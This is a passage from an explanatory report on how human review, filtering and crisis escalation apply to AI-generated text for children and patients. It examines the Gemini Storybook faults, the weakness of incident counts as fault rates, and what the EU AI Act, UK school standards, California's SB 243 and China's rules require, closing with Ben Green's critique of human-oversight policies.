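The same announcement refers to hundreds of millions of interactions, so escalation has to be very selective. If a filter passed one in a thousand of 100 million conversations to reviewers, they would have 100,000 to read, which would take almost 17,000 hours at ten minutes each. A reviewer can read only 2,500 words in ten minutes, and safeguards weaken in long conversations, which would take more time. If reviewers read only the last few pages to save time, they could miss the messages that explain why the conversation is dangerous.

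### Gemini Storybook

Google's Gemini Storybook delivers its stories faster than a person could review them. Publishers Weekly reported on its launch in August 2025. A parent describes a story and an illustration style, and within seconds the app creates a ten-page book in any of 45 languages, with optional narration. Even at 30 words a page, an editor would need more than a minute to read the book.

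The first human reviewer is therefore the parent, if present. With narration, a child can hear the whole book while the parent is in another room.

Publishers Weekly reported mixed experiences. Sarah Dooley, who advises parents on AI, asked for a story about twins starting school. She was delighted with it, and reading it got her daughters talking about their nerves. Laura Holmes, a former Google product manager, reported nudity in pictures for stories about mermaids and aliens, and said the app drew fair-skinned children unless she specified otherwise. In the magazine's own test, some pictures showed children with their heads on backwards.

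Holmes has a commercial interest because she founded another interactive storytelling app, but a few examples are enough to show that such faults occur. She argued that Google should have had parents and early-childhood experts review the product before launch. These reviewers might well have caught the mermaids, but a review before launch cannot check the book that each child later receives.

Most of the specific complaints were about pictures, probably because an adult notices a backwards head at once. The same adult could miss the faults in the hedgehog story, especially if the drawings were charming. The complaints are therefore a poor guide to which faults are most common or most harmful.

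### Why incidents can't give a fault rate

To judge how well a service protects its readers, an outsider would need to know how many texts people read, how long a flagged text waits for a decision, and how many harmful texts reach readers anyway. Companies could help by publishing more about their human review. Latitude's chief executive told Vice that staff looked at stories only in "very few cases", but he gave no number. OpenAI's figures, as The Decoder reports them, are test scores, which measure none of these things, and a count of answers that experts reviewed.

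Incident reports can't supply the missing fault rate, which is the number of faulty texts divided by the number delivered. They include only the faults that somebody recognised and reported, and they rarely give the number of texts delivered.

Complaint counts can rank two services in the wrong order. Suppose one service sends out 3,650 bad stories a year to young children who read alone, and families report one in 500, or about seven. Another sends out 100 to parents who read aloud, and they report one in ten, or ten in total. The second service looks worse despite sending out far fewer bad stories. Publicity also distorts the counts. After the first angry posts about AI Dungeon, players had a reason to look for the filter's mistakes and share them, so the number of screenshots could have risen even if the filter was improving.

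Incidents still show what can go wrong, and a single serious one can justify changing or withdrawing a product. Estimating how often serious errors occur requires a random sample of the text readers received. Hospitals could review such a sample with fairly little work. In the Dartmouth test set of replies that clinicians had sent, the average message had 69 words and the average reply 55. Independent clinicians could read 3,000 pairs of that length in about 25 hours, plus the time to consult the patients' records. If they found no serious errors and could be trusted to notice them, the hospital could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000.

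A sample of the same size from a chat service would take far longer to read. If the average conversation had 5,000 words, reading 3,000 conversations would take 1,000 hours. Many users would also object to a stranger reading their conversations.

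## What laws and official standards require

As of December 2026, none of the main rules on AI-written text for vulnerable readers clearly requires a company to have a person read every text before delivery. They contain four other kinds of requirement, and a company may be subject to several of these or none.

| What the rule asks for | Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person who reads the text, as an alternative to a label | EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | In force since 2 August 2026 |
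| A person able to intervene | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| Automatic filtering and monitoring | UK Department for Education's product safety standards | Official guidance for England, not a law |
| Escalation in a crisis | California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Escalation in a crisis | China's rules on human-like interaction services | In force since 15 July 2026 |

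### Human review instead of a label

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires organisations to label some of the AI-generated text they publish. They can leave out the label if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The duty covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that "published" means open to a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated readers. One of their examples of covered text is a lifestyle article that compares diets for a disease. The duty does not cover fantasy novels or a chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see. The bedtime stories are therefore excluded for two reasons,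 either of which would be enough: they are fiction, and each goes to a single family. Discharge advice for one patient would also be excluded, although a mistake there could do more harm than one in the diet article.

Other parts of Article 50 do apply to services like these. A chatbot provider must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and if the audience includes children, the notice must be simple enough for them to understand. Companies that provide text generators must also mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, certain systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Neither the notice nor the marking rule requires anyone to check whether a story is suitable for the child who receives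 it.

For text that falls under Article 50(4), the European Commission requires one or more people with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance and at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, automated review, a quick approval and merely having an editorial policy are each insufficient. If one AI system writes an article, another edits it and a person then corrects the grammar, the article still needs a label.

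The exception also stops applying if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text. For example, if a doctor approves a health website's page on fasting and a model then rewrites it in simpler words for teenagers, the new version needs its own review or a label. This is sensible because the rewrite could easily drop a warning about eating disorders.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced in June. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories need a policy that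 names who holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures for review before publication. They don't have to document the review of each text.

The Commission's explanation of human review doesn't mention sampling, but sampling almost certainly doesn't qualify. The exception applies to each text that has been reviewed, so if editors read 100 of a website's 10,000 articles, the other 9,900 need labels. A company might argue that its editor controls the whole output because she can reject any article, but she can't reject an article on substantive grounds if nobody has examined its substance. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. An inspector could struggle to tell sampling from full review, because signatories don't have to keep a record for each text.

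A company that reviews only a sample of its AI-generated text can still publish legally by labeling the text as AI-generated, which will usually be cheaper than reviewing all of it. If a health website published 200 AI-written articles a day, each 1,000 words long, checking one day's articles would take about 228 hours at 41 seconds per ten-word clause, which is about the speed of Krishna and colleagues' annotators. Adding a label takes very little time, but it doesn't correct errors such as a wrong dose. A company that omits both the label and the review risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

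### A person able to intervene

Article 14 of the Act covers high-risk systems, which include AI for specified uses, such as grading students and deciding school admissions, and AI in some regulated products. It was originally due to apply to the specified uses in August 2026, but the EU postponed it with an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the rules for high-risk uses in areas such as education now apply from 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028.

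The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
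- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

None of this requires anyone to read each output. Article 14 is most specific about systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Article 14 has no equivalent rule for text, so one person with a stop button could in principle oversee a system that writes thousands of school reports a day. The button would prevent further reports, but it wouldn't help that person find bad ones already sent.

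Laws rarely mention automation bias, and this requirement is modest. The provider has to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, but does not have to show that they resist it. In the trial described earlier, faulty advice misled even physicians trained in AI. A provider could put a warning beside every draft and claim to have complied, even if overseers approved the drafts as readily as before.

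In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act concentrates on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and creates a duty of awareness that is hard to enforce. For example, a company that sells drafting software to a hospital can add a warning, but the hospital decides how many messages a physician must answer before lunch. A regulator could more easily enforce a rule about results, such as a minimum share of planted errors that overseers must catch at their normal workload.

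The story service would probably not count as high-risk, because entertaining a child at bedtime isn't among the listed uses. A tool that drafts replies to patients may count, depending largely on whether its purpose makes it a medical device. The Act's categories don't correspond to how vulnerable the reader is, so a system that marks essays faces stricter oversight rules than one that talks to a lonely nine-year-old every evening.

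### Filters and monitoring in schools

In January 2025, the UK Department for Education first published its expectations for generative AI products in schools. It issued an expanded version, *Generative AI: product safety standards*, in January 2026. The standards are mainly for the companies that develop these products and the schools and colleges that choose them.

The standards rely mostly on software. A product for pupils has to block harmful and inappropriate content reliably, and the filtering has to:

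- stay effective for the whole length of a conversation;
- take account of the pupil's age, needs and level of risk;
- use the context of the conversation;
- cope with other languages, misspellings and abbreviations.

The first of these is the hardest to meet, because most of the guard models that Chen and colleagues tested lost much of their recall as texts grew longer. A supplier that tested its filter only on single questions would have little basis for claiming that the filter works forty minutes into a chat.

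The product must log what pupils ask and what the model answers. It must alert a member of staff when a pupil looks for or reaches harmful material, or writes something that may disclose abuse or another danger. When it blocks something, it should explain why in language that suits the pupil's age, so that a six-year-old whose story stops is less likely to think she did something wrong. Reports to staff should be clear to non-experts and shouldn't create too much work.

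Flagged conversations can create too much work for staff if the filter's false-positive rate is high. Suppose a school's 1,000 pupils have two conversations each a day and the filter wrongly flags 2% of those conversations. Staff then get about 40 false alarms a day, which take almost seven hours to review at ten minutes each. The school could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more of the children who are in trouble.

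The standards also require suppliers to test products with a diverse and realistic range of users, and to test new versions before release. Such tests are closer to the evidence a school needs than a promise of human oversight, because they can show how often a filter fails. But the standards don't set a minimum recall, the share of harmful answers a filter must catch, so two suppliers can both claim to filter "reliably" when one product catches 90% and the other 50%. A school comparing them should ask for recall on whole conversations, separately for explicit and implicit harm.

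### What has to happen in a crisis

California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots, which are systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The law is unlikely to cover a service that only writes stories, but it might cover a storytelling character that remembers a child and asks about her day.

Under the enacted text in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, an operator may not let its chatbot engage with users unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline, and the operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours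 to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

Software can do all of this, and the law doesn't require a person to read or join the conversation. The referral puts the user in touch with somebody outside the company only if she decides to call. Because the reminder comes only after three hours, a girl who chats for an hour every evening may never get it, even if she has stopped talking to her friends. The duties to minors also depend on what the operator knows, so they may not protect a ten-year-old who never gives her age.

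From July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the reports include the number of crisis referrals but no personal information about users. That number is a poor measure of safety. Suppose two services each have 1,000 users who write about suicide in a year, and the first detects 900 of them while the second detects 300. The second would report a third as many referrals, and a reader could conclude that its users were in less distress.

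An independent audit could test for the missed cases, and an earlier version of the bill would have required third-party audits. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments replaced these audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its support because of this and other changes. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, a summary in a database of AI laws, lists civil remedies for violations. These give users some means of enforcement, but a family has to know that something went wrong before it can sue.

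China's rules cover services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft of them for comment that went much further than SB 243. Providers would have to recognise extreme emotions and signs of dependence. If a user's life or health seemed to be at risk, the service would have to offer comfort, encourage the user to seek help and provide a way to get professional assistance. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the provider would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

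A consultation draft isn't binding, so a provider has to check the takeover clause against the final rules, which took effect in July 2026. Human takeover would fill the largest gap in SB 243 by giving users a person to talk to without requiring them to call anyone. It is also expensive and difficult to do well. A 5,000-word conversation takes 20 minutes to read, and a child in danger can't wait that long. The person taking over will have to start from the last few messages or a model's summary, and may miss important details, such as why the child is frightened of her stepfather.

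Contacting a guardian can also make things worse. If the guardian is hurting the child, he learns from an automatic call that the child has told someone. A good protocol would let the person who has taken over choose a different adult, which requires training and some knowledge of the family. The takeover also depends on detection, and a child who presents his own plans as fiction may never make the explicit statement that would trigger it.

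### Does requiring oversight make people safer?

Ben Green made the best-known case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that gave people some role in overseeing algorithms used for government decisions, such as who gets a benefit or stays in jail. Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and often can't tell the two apart. He also argues that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the person overseeing the algorithm, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on an employee who had little chance of preventing it.

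Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once someone is looking over it.

The first step of Green's argument applies fairly well to AI-written text, since the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed many faulty drafts. The second step is a claim about politics that the experiments on reviewers don't test, but it is plausible. A story service that could advertise "every story checked by an editor" might launch a product it would otherwise have held back, even if the editor had thirty seconds per story.

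Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight, which would shift the burden of proof from the employee who reviews each case to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and decide whether to approve it.

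Applied to the story service, Green's proposal would mean testing the editors with planted faults before launch. If they caught only 30%, the company couldn't count them as its main safeguard, and would have to improve the model, narrow the product or switch to a library of reviewed stories. But Green wrote about governments, and a private company has no voters to approve its plans. A regulator would have to approve them instead, and would need enough staff to judge the evidence. Approval can also go out of date, because a model update may change the faults editors need to find.

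The best defence of individual review is that it can put right a mistake in a particular case, which an institution's approval of a system can't. Evidence that the system works well on average doesn't help a patient who received the wrong advice, or a player whom AI Dungeon's filter banned for something the model wrote. They need a person who can look at their case, give reasons and reverse the decision. When a company makes a significant decision about someone entirely by machine, EU data protection law already gives that person the right, in many cases, to demand human intervention and contest the result.

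Reviewing a text after a complaint is also easier than screening. The complaint usually identifies the passage, and complaints are much more likely than ordinary texts to involve a real fault, so the reviewer isn't searching for something rare. Krishna and colleagues' annotators were very accurate when they knew where to look, so people who miss faults when screening may still judge complaints well.

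Naming a responsible person or company helps too, provided that they also control the reviewers' working conditions. Article 50(4) allows the publisher to hold editorial responsibility, and the European Commission says that the publisher's contact details should be easy to find. A publisher that holds this responsibility remains answerable for what an editor misses, even if it gives her only thirty seconds per article. A rule that named only the editor would make her the scapegoat that Green describes.

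Green's proposal allows for this kind of review, since he objects to oversight that nobody has shown to work. The harder problem is that an appeal depends on someone making it. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities, but a six-year-old who has learned from a story about a hedgehog that getting hurt brings friends would not know to complain. A right of appeal protects her much less than testing the service before it reaches her.
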